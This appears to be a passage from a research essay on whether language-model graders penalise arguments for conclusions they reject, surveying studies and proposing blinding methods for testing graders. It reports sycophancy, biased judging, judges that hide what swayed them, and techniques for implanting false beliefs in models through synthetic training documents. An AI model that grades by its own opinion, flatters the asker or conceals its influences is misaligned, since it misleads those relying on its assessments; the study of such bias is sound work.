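Essays also rely on conclusions that new information can overturn. For example, a reader who is told about a bird can conclude that it probably flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise such conclusions. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, recognised 95% of the time that new evidence weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time. The model was keeping a conclusion it had already drawn, which is confirmation bias rather than belief bias. Still, the result shows that a model can correctly describe the force of a reason and then ignore it in its verdict. A model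 grader could likewise write a fair comment on an objection and then fail to change the mark.

A mechanical check would be much harder to build for an essay. A theorem prover can confirm that a translated argument is valid, but not that the translation matches what the student meant. The competition's organisers could check the answers because every syllogism had a known form, and even so their answer key contained mistakes. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula has the same limitation because it relies on a model's accuracy, which can only be measured against right answers. Most philosophy essays have no right answer, so researchers have to compare the marks a model gives to matched arguments for different conclusions.

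## How language models grade arguments in prose

Language models favour one side on many disputed questions, and this affects which arguments they accept. It is less clear whether it also affects the marks they give. No published experiment seems to have had a model grade matched philosophical arguments for popular and unpopular conclusions, so the evidence comes from studies of related behaviour, such as how often models take sides, which debaters they agree with and whether they detect bad reasoning.

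### How a conclusion could change the mark

A model could learn an opinion in training and apply it when it grades. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, asked nine models about disputed American issues, from employer vaccine mandates to whether golf is a sport. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it had read any arguments. Five of the models answered questions on all 107 issues. On 21 of those issues, all five almost always took the same side as one another, and a panel of different models would not correct a bias they share.

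A model could also check an argument's conclusion instead of its reasoning. Much of the work that models grade has a right answer. In mathematics, for example, a wrong answer is a reliable sign of a mistake in the reasoning. A model that graded a philosophy essay this way would compare the thesis with its own view and mark any disagreement as an error.

Or the model could match the view of the person who asks, which researchers call sycophancy. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which models' feedback on writing leaned heavily towards the opinion expressed in the prompt. If a teacher asks for a mark on "this student's attempt to prove that tables don't exist", that wording may lower the mark.

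These explanations make different predictions. If the penalty comes from the model's own opinion, it should stay the same no matter who asks for the mark. If it comes from sycophancy, it should reverse when the teacher's opinion does. A grader that checks only conclusions should give nearly the same mark to careful and careless essays for the same thesis.

### Judging questions that divide people

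For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers. Some are moral dilemmas, such as whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Others concern politics, manners, taste or unsolved scientific problems, such as whether parallel universes exist. Where the researchers had records of people's answers, they kept only questions on which people were closely divided.

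The researchers first asked five models to agree, disagree or call the question debatable. One copy of a model then wrote up to 100 words for each side, and another copy checked that neither text conceded to the other. The same five models served as judges. In single scoring, the judge read one text at a time and scored it from 0 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. In paired scoring, the judge read both texts and chose the better one or declared a tie. They ran each kind of scoring three times and varied which side came first.

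The table gives the results for 100 political and social controversies from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public debates.

| Model | Called the question debatable | Gave both texts the same mark | Declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 23% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 26% | 0.3% |
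| Mistral 7B | 99% | 30% | 13% |

Models that called nearly all of these questions debatable usually favoured one side when they judged texts about them. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that a model's neutral answers may be only a facade.

Single scoring sometimes gave the opposite result. One set of questions asked whether somebody had caused a harm. For example, one asked whether a father caused his son's injuries when he stopped to help an injured stranger, so a neighbour drove the son home and a drunk driver hit the car. Claude 3.5 Haiku called only 22% of the questions in this set debatable, but it gave both texts the same mark 79% of the time. In more than half of cases, therefore, it must have favoured one answer and still marked the two sides equally, as a fair grader would.

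From reading the judges' explanations, Radharapu and colleagues got the impression that the judges gave more weight to the quality of the reasoning and presentation than to the side taken, and often declared a tie when both texts were well argued. They don't report how often this happened, but an experiment with GPT-4o supports their impression. When the texts were bare answers such as "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave them very low marks and hardly ever took a side. If it had simply been rewarding the answer it agreed with, it should still have marked one higher than the other, although marks so close to zero leave little room for a difference.

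In another test, two copies of a model debated each question for three rounds before a judge chose a winner. The share of ties depended on the judge model and hardly at all on the debating models. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges stick to their initial stance, but a steady rate of ties doesn't show that the judge kept choosing the same side.

### Why choosing a side is not yet a penalty

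The two texts about each question differed in more than their conclusions. One might have had a better example or a clearer opening, which would justify a higher mark. Even a judge with no preference would seldom give both texts the same mark. If its marks were equally likely to be 6, 7, 8 or 9 whatever the text concluded, it would give the two sides different marks 75% of the time, and the average difference would be 1.25 points. The real judges' marks differed by an average of 1.13 points, so most of the single-scoring results in the table are about what an unbiased but erratic judge would produce.

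A conclusion penalty consistently counts against arguments for a particular conclusion. To find one, researchers would have to show that different texts defending that conclusion keep losing. Judging the same two texts three times doesn't help, because a fair judge would also choose the same text every time if that text were better.

Differences in style could easily produce a penalty that looks like belief bias. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing, but hardly did so for mathematics answers. If a model writes more stiffly when it defends a view it rejects, a grader could mark the text down for style alone.

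The judges' stated reasons are better evidence of a conclusion effect than the shortage of ties. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, and that the judges favoured vegetarianism for its health and environmental benefits. A judge that gives such reasons seems to be answering the question instead of comparing the texts. But these are selected examples, and nobody has counted how often such reasons occur.

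### Arguments from the left and the right

A much larger study of political debates, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), varied the conclusion and the speaker's politics separately. It tested three Qwen models and Llama 3 70B. The researchers began with 5,376 debates from Debate.org, where people argued over several rounds, and had a model respond in place of the human opponent. By the fifth round, the models were accepting 39% of arguments from left-wing debaters, 16% from right-wing debaters and 3% from the radical right.

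Real debaters choose their topics and differ in skill, so those gaps could have many causes. The researchers therefore ran nearly 150,000 conversations with simulated debaters about the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. In the most informative version, debaters of every political type argued for both sides. A left-wing debater might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because the state is overreaching. Other models recorded whether the model under test accepted each argument, which it could do without changing its own answer. The table shows how often it had accepted the argument by the end of the conversation.

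| Debater | Defending the progressive position | Defending the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 37% |
| Radical right | 46% | 11% |

Acceptance rose by 43 percentage points when left-wing debaters defended the progressive position instead of the conservative one, and by 35 points when radical-right debaters did. The debater's politics also affected acceptance when the position stayed the same. After adjusting for the model's starting opinion and other factors, Elbouanani and colleagues estimated a 13.6-point gap between ordinary left-wing and right-wing debaters.

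Both debaters defended the same conclusion, so that 13.6-point gap can't be a penalty for the conclusion. The models may have judged the left-wing premises more plausible or reacted to signs of the speaker's politics, as a teacher might react to a student who seems conservative.

The effect of the position is closer to a conclusion penalty, but accepting an argument is different from giving it a good mark, since a teacher can agree with an essay and still give it a C. The two sides' arguments were also different texts, written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Human annotators checked that they were of comparable quality, but the study reports agreement figures only for the arguments' politics (92%) and side (96%). If the conservative arguments were weaker, some of the gap would be justified.

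The researchers gave the debaters different levels of competence, which also allows a rough check on the models' sensitivity. Converted to percentages, the results show that for progressive positions the models accepted about 70% of expert arguments and 63% of incompetent ones. For conservative positions, they accepted about 32% and 19%. The d′, the measure of sensitivity from the syllogism experiments, is about 0.2 for progressive positions and 0.4 for conservative ones. The models were therefore much stricter about conservative conclusions, but also slightly better at telling skilled arguments for them from unskilled ones. Some people show the same pattern with syllogisms. However, these figures are pooled, which can distort d′.

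Sycophancy doesn't explain the results well. The model still favoured the left when a left-wing and a right-wing debater took part in the same conversation, where it could not simply agree with whoever was speaking. In the Debate.org debates, it chose the left-wing participant in 61% of comparisons and the right-wing one in 33%. Its choices were only weakly related to human readers' votes. It chose the winner of the vote 57% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

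The strongest evidence that the preference comes from training is an experiment in which Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The copy trained on Wikipedia accepted left-wing debaters' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing debaters'. For the copy trained on Grokipedia, the gap was −1.2 points. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. A school that replaced one model grader with another could therefore unknowingly change which essays are at a disadvantage.

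### Can an argument change a model's answer?

A strongly biased reader would dismiss arguments for conclusions they reject. Triedman and Shmatikov tested whether models do this by showing them about a thousand human-written arguments from ProCon. A model saw arguments for only one side, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both, and then had to choose a side. The researchers worded the questions neutrally to avoid hinting at what the person asking believed.

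The models often changed their answers. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal when shown only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when shown only arguments against it. This is evidence against a simple bias in which a model rejects whatever it disagrees with, although a model with no initial preference is the easiest to persuade.

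Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that models are open-minded on most issues, but the scores they report are less favourable. The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only shifts that reverse a model's original answer. A model that began firmly on one side and switched whenever most of the arguments opposed it would score about 33. The five models that covered every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1, so arguments must often have failed to reverse their answers, or reversed them by small margins.

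In one of the largest shifts, Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act when it read only arguments against it, but opposed it only 7% of the time when it also read a single argument in favour. The model may have been unusually responsive to a dissenting argument, or it may already have favoured the Act and given most weight to the one argument on its side, which would be a prior belief effect.

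Arguments occasionally moved a model's answers in the opposite direction, but these reversals were rare and mostly small. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one. Claude Opus 4 had the most reversals, with 26, but Triedman and Shmatikov attribute these to the fact that it often refused to answer when it had no arguments to read, including 83% of the time on gun control. It stopped refusing once it was given arguments, even balanced ones.

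All of this concerns what a model ends up believing, which can differ from how it grades an argument. Someone can be persuaded by an argument they would grade as mediocre, or admire an argument without changing their mind.

### Attempts to reproduce motivated reasoning

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. The original experiments, published between 2013 and 2016, had 8,558 participants and covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. Psychologists call reasoning "motivated" when a wish to reach a particular conclusion guides it. The original experimenters encouraged some participants to reason this way, for instance by telling them they would have to justify their party loyalty, and encouraged others to be accurate.

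Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions, without telling them to play a person with particular politics. The models' opinions did not shift the way people's had. In two of the experiments, participants also rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy from 1 to 7. The models' ratings were weakly to moderately related to people's in one experiment and almost unrelated in the other.

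For each version of an experiment, Pate and colleagues compared the average opinion of the policy with how much stronger the arguments in favour seemed than those against. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For people, tau was 0.79 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. For the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. The models' opinions of a policy were therefore less closely tied to their ratings of the arguments than people's were.

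Pate and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because a model that finds the arguments for a policy stronger ought to support that policy more. It could be a strength in a grader, since models that kept their opinions out of their ratings would show the same pattern. But careless ratings would also produce it, and the models' weak agreement with people makes carelessness a real possibility.

The study is weak evidence that models lack belief bias, because it tested whether an instruction or a mention of party politics changed their responses. A model could ignore these cues and still mark down arguments for conclusions it had learned to reject. Pate and colleagues also cite work by Dash and colleagues in which models assigned a political identity showed human-like motivated reasoning.

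Missing answers were another problem. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments, and how often a model declined usually depended on what it had just read. If a grader declines to mark some essays on one side of an issue, its average marks could make it look more or less fair than it is.

### Passing bad reasoning because the answer is right

Belief bias can also raise marks. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "fallacy oversight" to mean a judge's tendency to ignore errors in reasoning when the final answer is correct. They give two explanations of why 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One is that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, and the other is that 3.8 has fewer digits. Both reach the right answer, but the rule about digits would also make 3.1 greater than 3.25. A judge that passes the second explanation makes the same mistake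 as the students who accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeats this test with newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It uses 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. Another model then spoils the reasoning in the clearer answer without changing its result. A judge that had preferred the clearer answer should now switch to the other.

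Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original question twice. Their measure is:

fallacy oversight = share of verdicts that stay the same after the reasoning is spoiled + share that stay the same on a plain repeat − 1

If a judge kept 30% of its verdicts after the change and 96% when the test was repeated unchanged, its fallacy oversight would be 0.30 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.26. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and found them more biased overall than the 2026 language models. That comparison combines different biases, such as preferences for emotional language and for whichever answer comes first, so it is a poor guide to how often either kind of judge overlooks fallacies.

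A judge can fail the fallacy test even if the final answer doesn't affect its grading. Both final answers are correct, and the response containing the fallacy may still read better, so a judge that rewards clear prose would also keep preferring it.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investor pitch whose good presentation hid a fatal flaw. The company would sell private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren, but China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, both praising its professionalism. When the judges had to write down relevant background knowledge and draw up their own marking criteria before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

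In the larger experiment, this procedure made the judges agree less. Song and colleagues infer that the judges' earlier agreement came largely from shared attention to polish. But each judge was now using criteria it had written itself, which would reduce agreement anyway. When the researchers gave the judges a common list of headings, much of the agreement returned.

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from many biases at once. They started with seven known biases, used a model to discover more, and rewrote wrong answers to exploit them. Four out of five powerful models did no better than guessing on this test. The result shows how easily presentation can mislead a judge, but not how much of the failure came from overlooking fallacies.

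Asking about each quality separately may not solve the problem. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 qualities, with a separate request for each quality. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on the separate qualities 86% of the time on average. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better, but all of them found the same plan more specific. Agreement between models that chose different winners was only 68% on strategy and 64% on factual accuracy, which were among the qualities that mattered most to the overall choice. Perhaps the models' views on strategy and accuracy decided the winner. Or perhaps each model credited its preferred answer with a better strategy and better facts, which is how a conclusion penalty could get into the marks for separate criteria.

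In philosophy, fallacy oversight would mean grading essays more leniently when the model accepts their conclusions. Mahoney's referees did something like this when most of those who liked the paper's results missed a real error in it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model grader misses more errors in essays it agrees with.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how models mark arguments for unwelcome conclusions, using moral questions. The researchers measured the opinions of four models before asking them to argue. They asked each model each question five times, then asked a reworded version, and dropped the question if any model's answer changed. This left 145 of 300 questions. Most were dilemmas, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise, on which the models consistently sided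 with the law.

Each model then argued for both sides. In debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku, models won more often when they defended the side they believed. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat rate pairs of arguments in which the same model defended the side it believed and the side it rejected on the same question. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments for the rejected side higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance.

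Carro and colleagues measured the writers' beliefs but not those of the grader, GPT-5-chat. The grader may well have shared many of the writers' opinions, since two of the four writers were also OpenAI models. If it did, it was giving higher ratings to arguments for conclusions it rejected, which is the opposite of a conclusion penalty.

The arguments also had the same author but not the same structure or matching premises. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may write more elaborate arguments when they defend a view they reject. If the elaboration earns one extra mark and the grader takes off half a mark for the conclusion, the argument for the rejected side still scores half a mark higher, which hides the penalty. The study therefore suggests that any penalty was smaller than the advantage in writing, but it can't show that there was none. Its dilemmas are also much less extreme than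 the conclusions philosophers find hardest to grade fairly. Siding with a promise over the law is a respectable minority opinion, whereas almost everyone rejects the claim that nothing is ever wrong.

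## Ways to hide, reverse or vary the conclusion

Hiding an author's name can prevent bias about the author because the name is not part of the work. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested model graders by labelling answers with details such as the supposed author's race, gender or education, which can be deleted without changing the answers. Journals can remove names almost as easily. According to Lab Manager, a three-year randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* found that outcomes became similar across groups of authors when reviewers did not know who wrote a paper. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large study of conference submissions with more complicated results.

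Deleting an essay's thesis changes the essay, so researchers who want to hide it have to rewrite the argument, show it in stages or divide it among several graders. They can also leave the thesis visible and vary it to see whether the marks change. Asking graders what influenced them is no substitute for these methods. In *Value Leakage* (2026), labels on the answers swayed model graders, but none of the 1,500 sets of comments that the researchers checked mentioned this influence.

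A short version of a familiar argument for moral error theory, the view that nothing is right or wrong, can show how the methods differ. Many reasons for acting depend on what a person wants. For example, you have a reason to catch the Leeds train only if you want to go somewhere it stops. Morality seems to require reasons that apply whatever you want, such as a reason to keep a promise you would rather break. A premise of the argument is that no such reasons exist.

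### Mirrored arguments

The grader reads and marks a complete argument, including its conclusion. The researcher then compares this mark with the mark for an argument that has the same structure but the opposite conclusion.

| Line | For moral error theory | Against moral error theory |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If anything is morally wrong, then some reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want. | If nothing is morally wrong, then no reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want. |
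| Second premise | No reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want. | Some reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want. |
| Conclusion | Therefore nothing is morally wrong. | Therefore something is morally wrong. |

Both arguments have the form "if p then q; not q; therefore not p", so both are valid, and they use nearly the same words. A grader who calls only one of them valid has made a mistake, whatever she thinks about ethics.

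The premises are harder to match. The two second premises contradict each other, so they can be equally believable only to people who give each a 50% chance. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons exist, but the researcher would still need to have people rate each premise on its own. The first premises could differ in believability too. Someone might think that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, whatever they want, and that this has nothing to do with morality. That person would reject the first premise of the argument against error theory but could accept the first premise of the argument for it. A gap between the overall marks could reflect a fair opinion of the premises, so researchers should collect a separate mark for validity.

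A grader who reads both arguments in a pair may notice the pairing and deliberately give them the same mark. Tobia showed every participant both of his arguments about God. Their order made no difference to the ratings, but participants could still have been trying to look consistent. Giving each grader only one argument from a pair is safer.

The study also needs graders from both sides. If people who reject error theory call the argument for it invalid more often, they may be biased, or that argument may be harder to follow. If people who accept error theory make the opposite mistake, difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Few people accept error theory, so it helps to include some questions on which opinion is more evenly divided.

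### Replacing the content words

A researcher can keep an argument's structure and replace its subject with letters or invented terms. The two arguments about morality then become:

> If anything is a brell, then some dovs are trusk. No dovs are trusk. Therefore nothing is a brell.

> If nothing is a brell, then no dovs are trusk. Some dovs are trusk. Therefore something is a brell.

Nobody has an opinion about brells, so the grader can judge only whether the conclusion follows. This makes the invented versions a useful baseline for the real ones. Suppose that with invented words, 85% of graders call the first argument valid and only 70% call the second valid, perhaps because its first premise contains two negatives. The first argument, the one for error theory, is easier to follow, so it should also have a clear lead when the arguments are about morality. If 80% of graders call each of those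 real versions valid, the result looks fair, but the subject matter must have removed that lead. The same comparison would have tested whether Tobia's theists found the atheistic argument harder to follow.

The choice of notation matters. In an early comparison by Muhamad and colleagues, accuracy on syllogisms in their original wording was 92.1%, with a content effect of 10.6 on the competition's measure. Rewriting them as plain sentences about A, B and C raised accuracy to 99.0% and cut the content effect to 2.1. But a more technical notation lowered accuracy to 77.5% and left a content effect of 8.2. Graders who struggle with the symbols will make mistakes unrelated to the original argument.

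The person rewriting an argument can also make mistakes. Muhamad and colleagues give an example with the premises that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, and the conclusion that all cats are animals. In their version with letters, "all cats are animals" is a premise and the conclusion is that all cats are felines. Both versions are invalid, so checking the final answers would not have caught the mistake. A second person should translate each argument back into ordinary words before any grader sees it.

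Graders may still be able to guess some of the subject. A philosopher who knows that the test is about philosophy may guess that "nothing is a brell" stands for some sceptical view. The subject is much easier to guess if the researcher replaces only the words "morally wrong", because "reasons that apply to everyone, whatever they want" is a common description of morality. But if the researcher replaces every content word, the grader can't judge the premises at all. The method is also hard to extend to a full essay, which may persuade mostly through examples that make no sense without their content.

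### Grading the premises before the conclusion

To get an opinion of the premises that does not depend on the conclusion, the researcher can show the argument in stages:

1. The grader reads "If anything is morally wrong, then some reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want" in a list of premises from unrelated arguments, and says how likely it is to be true.
2. Later in the list, the grader reads "No reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want" and rates that.
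3. The grader sees both premises with the conclusion, "Therefore nothing is morally wrong", and says whether it follows.
4. The grader says how likely the conclusion is, gives the argument an overall mark and may revise the earlier ratings. The researcher keeps both sets.

A grader can't tell from the premise in step 1 alone what the argument will conclude, because another writer could add that some things are morally wrong and conclude that some reasons do apply to everyone. Once she has both of the argument's premises in mind, she can work out the conclusion. The list therefore needs other premises between them, and researchers should vary which premise comes first.

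The researcher compares each grader's later ratings with her own first ones, so differences between graders matter less than they do with mirrored arguments. Suppose a grader gives "No reasons for acting apply to everyone" a 60% chance of being true at first and 20% after she sees the conclusion. The conclusion has clearly changed her rating, but the change may be fair. The researcher can ask her why her rating fell. She may have thought of a reason that does apply to everyone, or she may be able to say only that the conclusion is absurd.

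To hide an essay's conclusion, the researcher would cut the title, introduction and final paragraph, and have the grader mark the rest before seeing the whole essay. Good students mention their thesis throughout, so the remaining text also needs careful editing. Some evidence suggests that marking individual steps reveals differences that a mark for the answer misses. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a test of how models connect ideas, compared the two kinds of marking on 100 chains of reasoning. A model grader that looked at outcomes gave similar marks to correct answers, while one that scored the steps separated better reasoning from worse. This doesn't show whether the marks for the steps were free of belief bias.

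### What trials of results-free review have found

Scientific journals have also tried having referees judge studies before seeing the results. *Decisions, decisions* explains that referees of a registered report assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the referees approve, the journal accepts the paper in principle, whatever the results. In results-free review, the study is already finished, but editors and referees first read the paper without its results. BioMed Central describes a second stage in which they read the complete paper to check that its conclusions don't stray unjustifiably from the question and methods.

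Results-free review is the closer precedent for essays, because a philosopher normally knows the conclusion before writing up the argument. *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias* notes the objection that, under results-free review, authors who know their results can write the introduction and methods with hindsight. Similarly, an essay with its thesis removed could still contain premises that the writer worded to lead up to the thesis.

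Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, argued for a pilot at the journal *BMC Psychology* that would hide results from reviewers. Some journals already told reviewers to judge only whether a study was rigorous, but Button and colleagues doubted that reviewers could do this fairly after seeing the results. Early figures appear in Button, Clark and colleagues' *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial*. For 14 of the first 50 papers, the authors agreed to take part. Six of those papers had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days, compared with 82 for the journal's ordinary submissions. The pilot suggests that the procedure is practical, but it had no control group, so it can't show whether hiding the results made decisions fairer.

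*Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* reports more direct evidence from a randomised experiment with 413 participants, most of them academics in journalism. Participants first said what they believed about three disputed findings, including that girls do worse in maths tests after being reminded of negative stereotypes. They then rated their interest in reporting real studies, but a random half did not see the results.

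On a seven-point scale, participants who saw the results preferred studies that agreed with their beliefs by 0.18 points, while those who did not see the results preferred studies that disagreed by 0.11. A difference that large between the groups would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But neither preference was clearly different from zero, so there was little bias to remove. The researchers also told the group without results to judge how each study was designed and conducted, which may explain part of the difference.

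Hiding a paper's results doesn't stop reviewers from judging it partly by their beliefs, because they can still see the hypothesis. In 2016 a political science journal published a special issue of papers chosen without seeing their results. The editors sent ten of the 19 submissions to reviewers and accepted three. They thought the reviewers paid unusually close attention to each paper's theory and to whether the proposed study could test it. But many reviewers found it frustrating to judge a paper without its results. Reviewers also seemed reluctant to endorse studies that might find no effect, and some thought such a finding would be uninteresting because they had never found the theory plausible.

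Philosophy graders could do the same with an essay's topic. Someone who knows only that an essay is about whether anything is morally wrong may expect a defence of error theory, since few students would bother to argue that some things are.

How much a journal gains depends on how biased its reviewers were to begin with. Discover describes an experiment in which reviewers for a 2015 conference favoured significant results less than reviewers in most earlier studies had, perhaps because they were unusually aware of the problem. Better evidence may come from randomised trials that the Center for Open Science is organising at several journals. *The Registered Revisions Project* explains that when reviewers request new data or analyses, the authors submit a plan, and if the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the new results.

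### Giving separate steps to different graders

A single grader who rates the premises one by one may still work out the conclusion. The researcher can prevent this by giving the first premise to one person, the second to another, and the version about brells to a third, who judges its validity. A formula then combines their answers. If the premises are rated 80% and 60% likely to be true and the argument is valid, the conclusion should have at least a 40% chance of being true, or 48% if the premises are independent.

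Exam boards split up scripts for a similar reason. The *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes the halo effect, in which an examiner's impression of one answer affects the marks for the next. If a different examiner marks each question, random errors are also likely to cancel out. Ofqual says little research compares marking by question with marking whole scripts, but what there is suggests that marking by question is at least as reliable. AQA (2012), an exam board, says an examiner sometimes has a valid reason to look back at a candidate's earlier answer.

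Splitting is riskier for a philosophical argument than for an exam, because the steps depend on one another. The first premise of the argument for error theory is most plausible if a "reason" is something that counts in favour of an act. The second is most plausible if a "reason" is something that would motivate a person, since nothing motivates everybody regardless of what they want. Two separate graders could each accept their own premise on its more plausible reading. The grader who checks validity would miss the change in meaning, because the translator wrote "dovs" for both senses. Someone has to read the whole argument to check that its words keep the same meaning, and that person will know the conclusion.

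### Planting the same flaw

Researchers can also leave the conclusion in view and test how carefully graders look for mistakes. They put the same flaw into an argument for a conclusion that graders accept and an argument for one that they reject. With the mirrored arguments, exchanging the first premises is enough. The argument for error theory then reads:

> If nothing is morally wrong, then no reasons for acting apply to everyone, whatever they want. Therefore nothing is morally wrong.

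This argument has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p", which is invalid. Lying could be wrong even if liars who don't care about honesty have no reason to stop. The exchange introduces the same mistake into the argument against error theory. With these two invalid arguments and the two valid originals, the researcher has all four combinations of validity and believability that Evans and colleagues used in 1983, and can measure sensitivity and leniency separately for each conclusion.

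Planting the same flaw in two longer essays with opposing conclusions can help show how bias affects the mark. Graders might notice the flaw more often when they reject the conclusion, or they might notice it equally often but deduct more marks for it. The main difficulty is making the flaw equally visible and serious in both essays. A wrong date or a misquotation is easy to match but is a poor test of how graders assess reasoning. A logical error is more relevant, but it may matter more in one argument than in the other.

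In the trial with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, each version of the paper contained five subtle planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that showed no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. Even the reviewers of the no-difference version missed more than four out of five. Researchers should test planted errors beforehand and keep those that about half of graders notice, because there is little room for bias to show when almost everyone misses an error or almost everyone spots it.

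### Measuring or assigning the grader's belief

A researcher who doesn't know what each grader believes can't attribute a low mark for an unpopular conclusion to the grader's disagreement with it. Mahoney could only infer his referees' opinions. It is better to ask graders how likely they think the conclusion is, but asking just before the marking draws attention to the purpose of the study, and by the end the argument may have changed some minds. To get around this, Edwards and Smith asked about 45 different statements several weeks earlier.

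When a study measures beliefs instead of assigning them, people with different beliefs also differ in other ways. Philosophers who accept error theory have probably read more about it than those who don't, and may grade an argument for it higher or lower because they know the literature. Assigning beliefs at random would solve this. Koehler did so with fictitious scientific issues, but researchers can't assign people a view on whether murder is wrong.

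The obvious way to vary a model's beliefs is to tell it what to believe, but the results are hard to interpret. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. A model told to grade as an error theorist could similarly be acting out a stereotype of how error theorists think.

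Beliefs given to a model in its instructions are also shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Meta model believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the instructions contained the claim, the model would use it in related tasks, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. Training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted worked much better, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Grading is a form of critique, so an implanted belief in error theory might disappear when the model grades arguments.

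Training a new model for every belief also takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one small model on documents about thousands of false facts, so that it would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its instructions. They counted how often it acted on a new fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the instructions. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts, though these beliefs held up less well when challenged than beliefs produced by training a separate model for each.

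If implanting a belief worked for philosophical claims, a researcher could give the same essay to the same grader twice, once with a belief in error theory and once without, and attribute any difference in the marks to that belief. But both studies implanted factual claims, and a model may treat a philosophical thesis differently. Before using the model as a grader, the researcher should at least ask for its opinion in several ways and have another model argue with it.

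### Checking that the conclusion stayed hidden

After graders mark a disguised argument, and before they see the original, the researcher can ask them to guess its conclusion. A correct guess suggests that the disguise failed. Tobia used a similar question to check that participants had read each argument properly. He asked them to state its conclusion and excluded those who got it wrong.

Some graders will guess right by luck. Suppose there are two possible conclusions, a share k of graders have worked out the right one, and the rest guess at random:

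share who guess right = k + (1 − k)/2

k = 2 × (share who guess right) − 1

If 75% of graders guess the hidden conclusion correctly from two options, about half of all graders have worked it out and the rest are guessing at random. Suppose graders who know the conclusion take off eight marks when they reject it. Blinding would then reduce the average penalty only from eight marks to four. Graders who guess at random may also penalise whichever conclusion they have in mind, but they will be wrong as often as right, so this should not favour either side.

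A grader's mark can also influence her guess. If she finds an argument weak, she may assume that it supports a view she rejects. Discarding everyone who guessed right would therefore be a mistake, because those graders may have had a lower opinion of the argument from the start. Instead, the researcher can have a separate group of readers guess the conclusions without marking anything, ideally before the study begins. With model graders, the researcher can ask for the guess in a separate request, without asking for a mark.

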